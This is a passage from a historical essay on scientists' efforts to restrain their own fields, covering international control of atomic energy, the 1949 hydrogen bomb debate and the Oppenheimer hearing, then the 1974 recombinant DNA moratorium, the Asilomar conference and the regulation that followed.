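International control of atomic energy mattered more to the scientists, but they had less idea how to achieve it. The best plan came in March 1946 from a board advising Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The board thought that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. No country could then lawfully run such a plant, so finding a country running one would be sufficient warning.

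Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The negotiators disagreed about three things:

- **The order of events.** The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Under the American order the Soviets would open their country to inspection while only their rival had the bomb, and under the Soviet order the Americans would disarm before they could check anything.
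- **The veto.** The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in the United Nations and would not give up its one protection. It is doubtful whether Baruch's point was worth the quarrel, since a veto could hardly have stopped other countries from reacting if somebody had seized the plants.
- **Foreign ownership and inspection.** An authority that owned mines and plants inside the Soviet Union would have seen a great deal that Stalin wanted to hide.

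At the end of December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote settled nothing without Soviet consent, and after a few more years of talks the negotiators declared a deadlock. A softer American proposal might have done better, and National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)* lists the plan among the missed opportunities Bethe discussed. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor a few days before the vote. He seems unlikely to have stopped the programme for any plan that let foreigners in.

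Bethe recalled that Soviet conduct in these failed negotiations, as much as anything else, made many Los Alamos veterans willing to work on weapons again, at least part-time.

### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer can keep adding more of it, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. Teller had been captivated by the idea since 1942, and physicists called the proposed weapon the Super.

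*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the main participants in the debate over the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, changed sides, some repeatedly, rather than staying in fixed camps led by Teller and Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended work on the Super in 1944 and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. By early 1947, with the Baruch Plan failing, Fermi was urging it again and Oppenheimer was going along with it. Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949. Few people noticed these reversals because so little work was being done on the Super. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a total of eleven months on it between 1947 and 1949.

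In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Physicists had predicted that the Soviets would have a bomb about five years after Hiroshima. It took them four, but officials in Washington were shocked. The test confirmed the movement's claim that there was no lasting secret, but it also strengthened the people who wanted a bigger bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington and told McMahon they feared America could lose a war.

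Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if the Super was possible, scientists could at most delay it by some years. He thought international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the danger. In October 1949 he argued more urgently, telling Los Alamos that Soviet progress seemed at least as fast as American progress and that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

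This was the race argument, and there was very little evidence about the Soviet program to support it. Lawrence and Alvarez reasoned that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to leap ahead with a hydrogen bomb. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet efforts, and he took this as a reason to hurry.

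The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion, and eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had supported the project when Lawrence and Alvarez asked for his view, so his absence partly explains the committee's unanimity.

Several members changed their views sharply within weeks. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told Alvarez earlier that month that he was happy with the Berkeley plans. Oppenheimer wrote to Conant on 21 October that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", though he feared the country would come to rely on it. Conant opposed the weapon outright on moral grounds, and Galison and Bernstein think his stand freed others to reconsider. According to Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission, Rabi still disagreed with Conant on the Saturday, and Fermi thought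 one must explore the weapon and make it, then ask separately whether to use it. On the Sunday, Rabi and Fermi signed a statement calling it evil. The members had spent the weekend arguing with colleagues they respected about what the weapon was for, and had learned nothing new about Soviet physics in the meantime.

In the General Advisory Committee (1949) report, all eight members present opposed an all-out programme to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, but they split over how firmly the United States should renounce it. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons, and recommended producing more material for atomic bombs, intensifying work on battlefield weapons and using small amounts of fusion to boost fission bombs. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but warned that only building and exploding one could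 show whether a design worked.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Cyril Smith, Hartley Rowe, Oliver Buckley | Fermi, Rabi |
| View of the weapon | It might become "a weapon of genocide" | "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
| Recommendation | An unconditional commitment not to develop it | A public statement that starting a programme would be wrong, with an invitation to other nations to pledge the same |
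| If the Soviets built one | Existing atomic bombs would be an adequate reprisal | Existing atomic bombs would be adequate for retaliation |
| Hoped-for effect | Limit war by example | A pledge that other countries could check by detecting tests |

The minority's proposal avoided many of the problems that had defeated the Baruch Plan. It needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because a country would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and other countries could detect the explosion from far away. It also didn't require any country to give up a weapon it already had. But a country could secretly do most of the work of developing a bomb, then break the pledge when it was ready to test.

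The commissioners split three to two. In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), Lilienthal told Truman that the weapon would add nothing to American strength and would persuade much of the world that the country had resigned itself to war. Gordon Dean answered that renouncing it might give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He and Strauss preferred to approach Moscow secretly about controls first and build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, who sided with Lilienthal, argued more modestly that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

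On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would try to develop the hydrogen bomb. Bethe opposed the decision. He thought the only valid reason for it was that the Soviets might develop one too, and he could understand why that possibility had weighed on the president.

The committee's case for waiting did not depend on Soviet restraint. If American atomic bombs could deter an enemy that had the hydrogen bomb, the United States could wait even if the enemy did not. Over lunch during the October meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. He was probably wrong. The physicist Herbert York, introducing Bethe's essay in 1988, wrote that the Soviet programme had begun by 1949 if not earlier. Bethe judged in 1954 that the country would have been in a tolerable position even if only the Soviets had succeeded,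 and *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* later concluded that the committee had been basically correct. The United States did not wait, so this remains a judgement about what Stalin would have done with a temporary lead.

### Why Bethe and others worked on it anyway

Teller visited Bethe in October 1949 and asked him to come back to Los Alamos. Bethe was seriously tempted, but he refused after talking with Victor Weisskopf, who had helped Szilard with the 1939 publication ban. The two agreed that even if their side won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world afterward would not be one they wanted to preserve. Two weeks after Truman's announcement, Bethe wrote to Dean that he still thought it "morally wrong and unwise" to develop the weapon (Wellerstein 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*).

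By the summer of 1950, Bethe was working on the hydrogen bomb. The Korean War had begun in June, and the threat from the communist powers no longer looked hypothetical. Bethe said he hoped to prove that hydrogen bombs were impossible, which would have protected both sides better than any treaty. That hope was reasonable at the time, because the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett had just found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong and that the design would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen. Ulam and Fermi soon found further problems. Fermi had called the bomb evil and was now working on it too, though at this stage his work was making it look less feasible.

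In early 1951 Ulam and Teller came up with a different design for the hydrogen bomb, and by spring it was clear that the bomb could work. Bethe had joined the project because he hoped to prove the bomb impossible, but that cannot explain why he was back at Los Alamos in early 1952, when its scientists were solving the last major design problems. By then the government had decided to pursue the bomb, the Soviets might be close behind, and the project would have continued without him. That year he also argued against testing the resulting device, called Mike, but it exploded on schedule on 1 November 1952.

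The General Advisory Committee dropped its opposition to the hydrogen bomb even faster. In 1951 it accepted the new design and allocated more money for it than Los Alamos had requested. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the committee would never have opposed this design if it had been the proposal in 1949. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) includes his remark that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". To explain the committee's change of attitude, he told the hearing that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He gave the atomic bomb as an earlier example.

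If the 1949 objections to the Super had been purely moral, they should have grown stronger when a better design made the bomb more dangerous. They weakened instead, most likely because they had also rested on doubts that the bomb could be built. Those doubts made it easier to renounce, since the country might be giving up nothing. Once it clearly could be built, the Soviets could presumably build it too, and renouncing it alone looked much riskier.

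### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. It revoked the clearance in 1954 after a four-week closed hearing, according to Breaking Energy. The charges included his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer claimed he had opposed only a crash programme, but the commission's lawyer read him a statement he had signed, which said that a super bomb "should never be produced". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes his answer: "It opposed the program." Bethe testified for him, but Teller said he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands.

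Scientists protested in large numbers, including 214 at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. The council of the American Physical Society, quoted in a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, warned that advisers might now give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Official advising had been the scientists' best access to power since 1946, and Oppenheimer, the most influential adviser, had just lost his position partly because of the advice he gave. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022, long after his death.

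### Decline, and what came later

By then the mass movement had been over for several years. Drueding dates its practical end to about 1950, when money and political support ran out. Members had lost enthusiasm once the deadlock at the United Nations made it plain that the movement could not reach its main goal. Suspicion of communists did more damage. In the summer of 1946 a committee of scientists dismissed Daniel Melcher, the head of their own public-education organisation, and FBI documents show that they aimed to remove possible communist influence. From 1947 scientists with left-wing connections had trouble getting clearances. A congressional committee investigated Edward Condon, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, for years and never proved anything against him. The movement started telling its members to label political opinions as opinions. Einstein's Emergency Committee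 closed in 1951.

Most of the decline came before the Soviet test and the Korean War, though they are often blamed for it. They made a revival nearly impossible, because a public afraid of the Soviet Union had little interest in sharing control of atomic energy with it.

Some of the scientists carried on in smaller groups. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, which Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, also signed. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought Western and Soviet scientists together in private. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Their influence is hard to measure because the meetings were meant to let people suggest ideas without committing their governments.

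The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is the best evidence that scientists affected what states agreed to. The chemist Linus Pauling had led thousands of scientists in a campaign against the radioactive fallout from testing, and Mian and colleagues think this helped make the treaty possible. They are campaigning physicists themselves, but their claim is plausible because people cannot see fallout and were unlikely to demand an end to it unless scientists measured it and explained what it did.

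The two governments also had their own reasons for a ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them the year before, and a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop bombs. Both gave up little, since they could keep testing underground and did so for decades. They never agreed on the inspections that a complete ban would have needed. The treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Fermi and Rabi had counted on this kind of detection in 1949. Scientists seem to have had most influence when they could offer governments a limit that was easy to check and required little sacrifice, and when the public was already worried.

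### Arms limits and physicists' groups in 2026

The 1963 treaty has no expiry date, but limits on the number of weapons have been less durable. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) noted that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. It also mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August.

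No treaty has replaced it. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated. His administration wants an agreement that includes China, which has refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, and President Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. As of December there are no negotiations on reducing arsenals.

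Physicists' groups are much smaller than they were in 1946. The Federation of American Scientists still exists but now also works on issues such as pandemics, AI and weapons tests in space. In 2020 Mian and others founded the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction, which had just over 400 members by May 2021. It sends speakers to physics departments, mostly in places whose members of Congress sit on the armed services committees. In its first autumn, about 250 coalition members contacted Congress some 400 times, asking it to support an extension of New START and to remove $10 million for preparing new nuclear tests. They got both, though many other organisations lobbied for the same things. The extension ran for five years, the most the treaty allowed.

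## Why did molecular biologists halt their own experiments in 1974?

The molecular biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 acted before their technology had hurt anyone, and no government was asking them to stop. Their worries began with one experiment at Stanford University.

Paul Berg, a biochemist there, wanted to know how genes work in mammalian cells. He planned to carry bacterial genes into these cells using SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to do the reverse and copy SV40's genes in bacteria. She would join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and put the combined ring into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As the bacteria multiplied, they would copy the virus's genes, giving her plenty of each to study.

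In June 1971 Mertz described this plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape the laboratory and enter people. He telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

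Mertz already had doubts of a different kind. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she had taken a course with Ethan Signer, a biologist who warned that people might use gene manipulation for eugenics or war. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she had gone ahead partly because putting DNA into a bacterium seemed a long way from altering people. She had not seriously considered the risk of infection. After the course she told Berg that she would not continue, and she later said she had not wanted to be someone who "created a monster that killed a million people", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

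Berg was indignant at first and saw no real danger, but he asked other scientists what they thought. Some felt there was a line nobody should cross until they knew more. He also talked to virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They worked in a building that was a memorial to colleagues who had died of infections caught at work. By the end of 1971 he had decided not to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli* for the time being, and he asked Pollack to help him organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses.

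Berg gave up only that one step. His group still joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, making the first recombinant DNA from unrelated species, and published the result in 1972. That year Mertz also found a much simpler way to join DNA, which made the experiment the group feared easier for everyone else to do. When somebody at a meeting asked whether she had put her new molecules into bacteria, she said she had destroyed them in a steriliser.

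### From one laboratory to a whole field

About 100 scientists came to Berg's conference in January 1973. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans, and they talked mostly about laboratory safety. Francis Black of Yale worried that precautions would slow cancer research, and said that five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives it could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead might be people who had nothing to do with the work.

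Recombinant DNA became a problem for the whole field that summer. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular sequence. Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis had shown that the cut ends are "sticky", so any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI will attach to each other. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that each made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. They put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it.

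In June 1973 Boyer described this work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, although Cohen had reportedly made him promise not to. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon Edward Ziff and a colleague from his laboratory in Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning the scientists who were still there discussed them for about half an hour. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and to publish their request.

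The Singer-Söll letter, published in *Science* in September 1973, recognised that the technique might advance knowledge and improve health, but warned of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". In October Ziff published his own warning in *New Scientist*. The Spectator (1973) called it very unusual, and probably unique, for a research worker to publish such a warning.

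Meanwhile Berg kept getting telephone calls from scientists who wanted his materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked about the dangers, he found that they had not considered them. Even Berg's own student John Morrow worked with Boyer and Cohen, without telling him, to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, where it multiplied. Morrow had seen Mertz abandon her project and chose a frog gene because it was unlikely to alarm anyone. Yi argues that his success still contributed greatly to the moratorium, because it showed that bacteria could copy animal genes, and by implication the genes of animal viruses.

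In 1971 Berg could prevent the SV40 experiment by not doing it, because hardly anyone else knew how. By late 1973 any competent laboratory with the enzyme and a plasmid could do something similar, so his own restraint made little difference unless everyone else held back too.

The Academy asked Singer who should lead its committee, and she suggested Berg. On 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at MIT, including Watson and the virologist David Baltimore. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people to leave these experiments alone. That July Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boyer and Cohen were among its eleven signers. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two classes of experiment:

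- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

Their moratorium was narrow. They asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not stop, experiments that joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. They proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so scientists could expect to review the moratorium within months.

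Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone observed the moratorium, though many scientists disliked it. Berg and Singer were not neutral, but some people clearly gave up work they cared about. Baltimore set aside his polio studies. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions in some areas. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, complained that the letter calling for the moratorium was pompous. The version in *Nature* was also missing a word, which made it seem to ban research he had been doing for years.

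### What they knew about the danger

The case for stopping rested on a chain of events nobody had observed. For Mertz's experiment to cause an epidemic of cancer, the altered bacteria would have to escape the laboratory, live in people's guts or pass their new DNA to bacteria that could, and then expose human cells to the virus's genes in a form that caused tumours. The evidence was much better for some of these steps than for others.

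It was easy to believe that a microbe could escape from the laboratory. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling dangerous microbes. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. After the 1973 conference Berg had his own staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, although none was ill. The laboratory was the obvious source, but they could also have been exposed through contaminated polio vaccine, which many Americans had received.

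**Survival in the gut** was more doubtful. Laboratories mostly used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a patient in the 1920s and grown in culture ever since. In 1975 Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

**Harm to people** was the least certain step. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. But several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the data available in 1973 showed no change in their cancer rates. Nobody knew whether the virus would behave differently inside a bacterium.

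The obvious way to learn more about the risk was to do the experiments. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference* that judging the risk also required knowledge of virology, bacteriology and epidemics that the participants probably did not have. Some of the people who knew most about infection, including Anderson, were the least worried, but others were concerned. One was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with natural hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus. In 1971 he was reluctant to send samples even to Watson's laboratory unless the recipients agreed to take precautions.

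A short pause seems reasonable given what the biologists knew. It delayed some experiments by a few months, whereas a new infection might have been impossible to contain once it spread. This argument would have been much weaker for a long ban, because the losses from delay would have kept growing while the evidence remained limited.

### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. The reporters had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Almost all the other participants were scientists, many of whom did recombinant DNA research or planned to, and four were lawyers.

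The working group on plasmids reported first and proposed elaborate restrictions. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that the group's proposals would become law. Watson had signed the moratorium letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions.

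Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to restart progress at the meeting. He asked whether anyone there believed the work carried no hazard. Then he led a session on biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria, plasmids and viruses. That night, a group of scientists who worked on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, stayed up late and designed a safer phage.

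The idea of using weakened bacteria made agreement much easier because it gave scientists a way to continue. Air locks and filters make an escape less likely but cannot rule it out, and weakened bacteria that escaped would be less likely to survive. Suppose one experiment in a thousand lets bacteria out, and a weakened strain has a one-in-a-million chance of establishing itself outside. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is one in a billion. Nobody at Asilomar had measured such numbers, and most of the weakened strains did not exist yet, so the organisers said scientists must test them rigorously before relying on them.

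Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the resulting scheme in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It had four levels of risk, each with its own containment measures, and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Examples | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
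| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Most animal-virus DNA; DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards; weakened hosts and carriers |
| High | Giving new drug resistance to the more virulent human pathogens | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste and exhaust air; rigorously tested hosts and carriers |
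| Deferred | DNA from highly pathogenic organisms; toxin genes; cultures over ten litres that could make harmful products | None judged adequate |

The ranking was partly guesswork. Mammals and birds ranked above frogs because mammal and bird DNA seemed more likely to hide viruses that could infect people. At the time, many scientists took seriously a 1969 hypothesis that all vertebrates inherit dormant cancer-virus genes. Berg and colleagues called their estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them up or down. They also wrote that many of the dangers might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

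On the third evening the participants still disagreed about which experiments belonged at which level. After dinner three of the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin explained that they might have to pay damages if their work injured anyone, and that the workplace safety agency could claim authority over their laboratories.

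Dworkin recalled in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that points any lawyer would have found elementary struck the scientists as "novel, shocking, and frightening". He had advised them to regulate themselves too much rather than too little if they wanted to avoid outside control. Several people who wrote the conference statement told him the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced it. Berg later said that the lawyers had "put the fear of God into the audience".

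The organisers worked on that statement through most of the night and handed out about 2,500 words at 8:30 on the last morning. The meeting had to end by noon. People proposed amendments so quickly that Dworkin found it difficult or impossible to write them down, and Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Brenner asked for a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and it passed overwhelmingly.

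Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson. The next day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The organisers then revised the text for publication.

The lopsided vote is poor evidence that the scientists agreed about the danger, because they had argued over the classification until the last hour. But they all wanted to get back to work, and many feared what legislators would do if they went home without an agreement. Dworkin compared them to the inhabitants of an early New England town, who lived close together, badly needed to agree and tended to approve whatever their leaders proposed.

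### Did the organisers narrow the agenda to keep control?

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of recombinant DNA. According to Yi, the organisers had considered inviting Signer, Mertz's former teacher, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should direct research, and they did not invite him. His allies in Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

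The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and the historian Charles Weiner later criticised the participants for reducing a social question to a technical one. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes Weiner's complaint that they had concentrated "on the means, not the ends". In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually makes the public distrust them. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright calls Asilomar "an inherently political event", meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls.

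There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to keep control. Dworkin noticed that they put off almost every policy question until the third evening, yet repeatedly said it was crucial to avoid outside control. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

Some, or at least their universities, also had money at stake. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Few of the people at Asilomar heard of it. Cohen said he would not profit personally.

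Berg and Singer replied to the criticism in 1995, saying they had limited the agenda deliberately, partly because they had too little time and partly because uses such as human genetic engineering were speculative and "certainly not imminent". The urgent question was whether the experiments could make people ill. Capron, who had criticised the scientists in person, later brought many of them back to Asilomar with historians and ethicists. The group concluded that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed the questions, as he recalled in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

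The wish to avoid regulation cannot explain how the shift began. When Berg dropped his experiment in 1971, no legislator had heard of it, and saying nothing would have been the easiest way to keep outsiders away. Dworkin defended the organisers on similar grounds, arguing that they had halted their own work, alerted the public and invited reporters, and that probably none of them was better off for it. Fear of outside control became important later, and at Asilomar it seems to have made the rules stricter.

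The reply is more convincing as a reason for leaving out human gene alteration and biological weapons than for leaving out industrial uses. Nobody in 1975 was close to altering human genes in this way, and governments had already negotiated a treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect a month after the conference. Industrial uses were much nearer. In May 1974 *The New York Times* had described bacteria that might one day make insulin, and Stanford had thought the method valuable enough to patent. The scientists at Asilomar postponed growing some large cultures, but they left open who would enforce the rules in companies that took no federal money.

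## Did the rules on recombinant DNA last?

The 1974 moratorium lasted seven months, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory kept to it. Earlier, when Andrew Lewis began sharing his hybrid viruses, the NIH made recipients sign a memorandum promising to take precautions, but Fredrickson notes that some broke it. The moratorium was probably easier to keep because it was short and covered few experiments. In France, the government's research funder also enforced it when reviewing grants.

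The rules that replaced the moratorium had to last much longer. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme and made them a condition of its grants. Federal agencies paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so few university scientists could ignore the rules without risking their funding. Companies could, but Grace found that they generally complied too. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the committee their proposals. This kept the companies on good terms with the government at a time when Congress might have regulated them.

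The NIH also showed it would punish a scientist who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. An NIH inquiry found that he had violated both the guidelines and the regulations protecting human subjects. The agency penalised his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years. It could not impose such penalties on a company that took no federal money.

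### Cambridge and Congress

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a containment laboratory Harvard wanted to build. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, had told reporters that Harvard scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. Scientists spoke on both sides. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* lists Maxine Singer and Mark Ptashne as defenders of the research and Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard as critics.

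Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt and a review board of Cambridge residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. According to Distillations, the board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Wald and David Baltimore. Cambridge followed the board's advice and let the research go ahead, and it became the first American city to legislate on recombinant DNA, in effect turning the NIH guidelines into local law. The board, made up mostly of non-scientists, had studied the subject for several months and ended up close to the NIH's position, though many biologists had feared that public control would cripple their work.

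In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed requiring strict adherence to the guidelines, with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violators. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Berg told them that governing the content and methods of research would discourage young scientists from entering the field. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill under pressure from scientists, and none of the others became law. Companies without federal grants therefore remained free to ignore the guidelines, except where a state or city had its own rules.

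### What scientists learned about the danger

At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson had complained that few of the people writing the rules knew much about epidemics. In June 1977 about 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether anyone could make *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, cause epidemics. They reviewed studies in which K-12 soon disappeared from the guts of volunteers who had swallowed it, and attempts to make it dangerous by adding genes from disease-causing bacteria. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to the NIH that participants agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

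The Falmouth conclusion was well supported but narrow. K-12 might still pass its new DNA to a hardier strain of *E. coli*, and some participants thought this needed more study. An altered bacterium could also make a laboratory worker ill without starting an epidemic.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, tested something much closer to Robert Pollack's original fear, that gut bacteria might carry a tumour virus into an animal. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in rodents. Mice catch it from very small doses and then make antibodies, so even a slight infection is easy to detect. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues put the complete DNA of the virus into weakened K-12, using either a plasmid or a phage to carry it, and gave the products to mice. They published the main results in *Science* in March 1979:

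- Live bacteria carrying the virus's DNA in a plasmid infected no mice, whether the mice ate them or received them by injection.
- Purified plasmid DNA containing one copy of the virus's DNA did not infect mice either, unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA free with an enzyme.
- Phages carrying two copies joined end to end did infect some mice after injection, though far less efficiently than the virus itself.

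The number of copies matters because polyoma DNA is a ring. To insert one copy into a carrier, researchers must cut the ring open, which can interrupt the genes the virus needs. Two copies in a row contain a complete, unbroken set of these genes, which a mouse cell can splice out.

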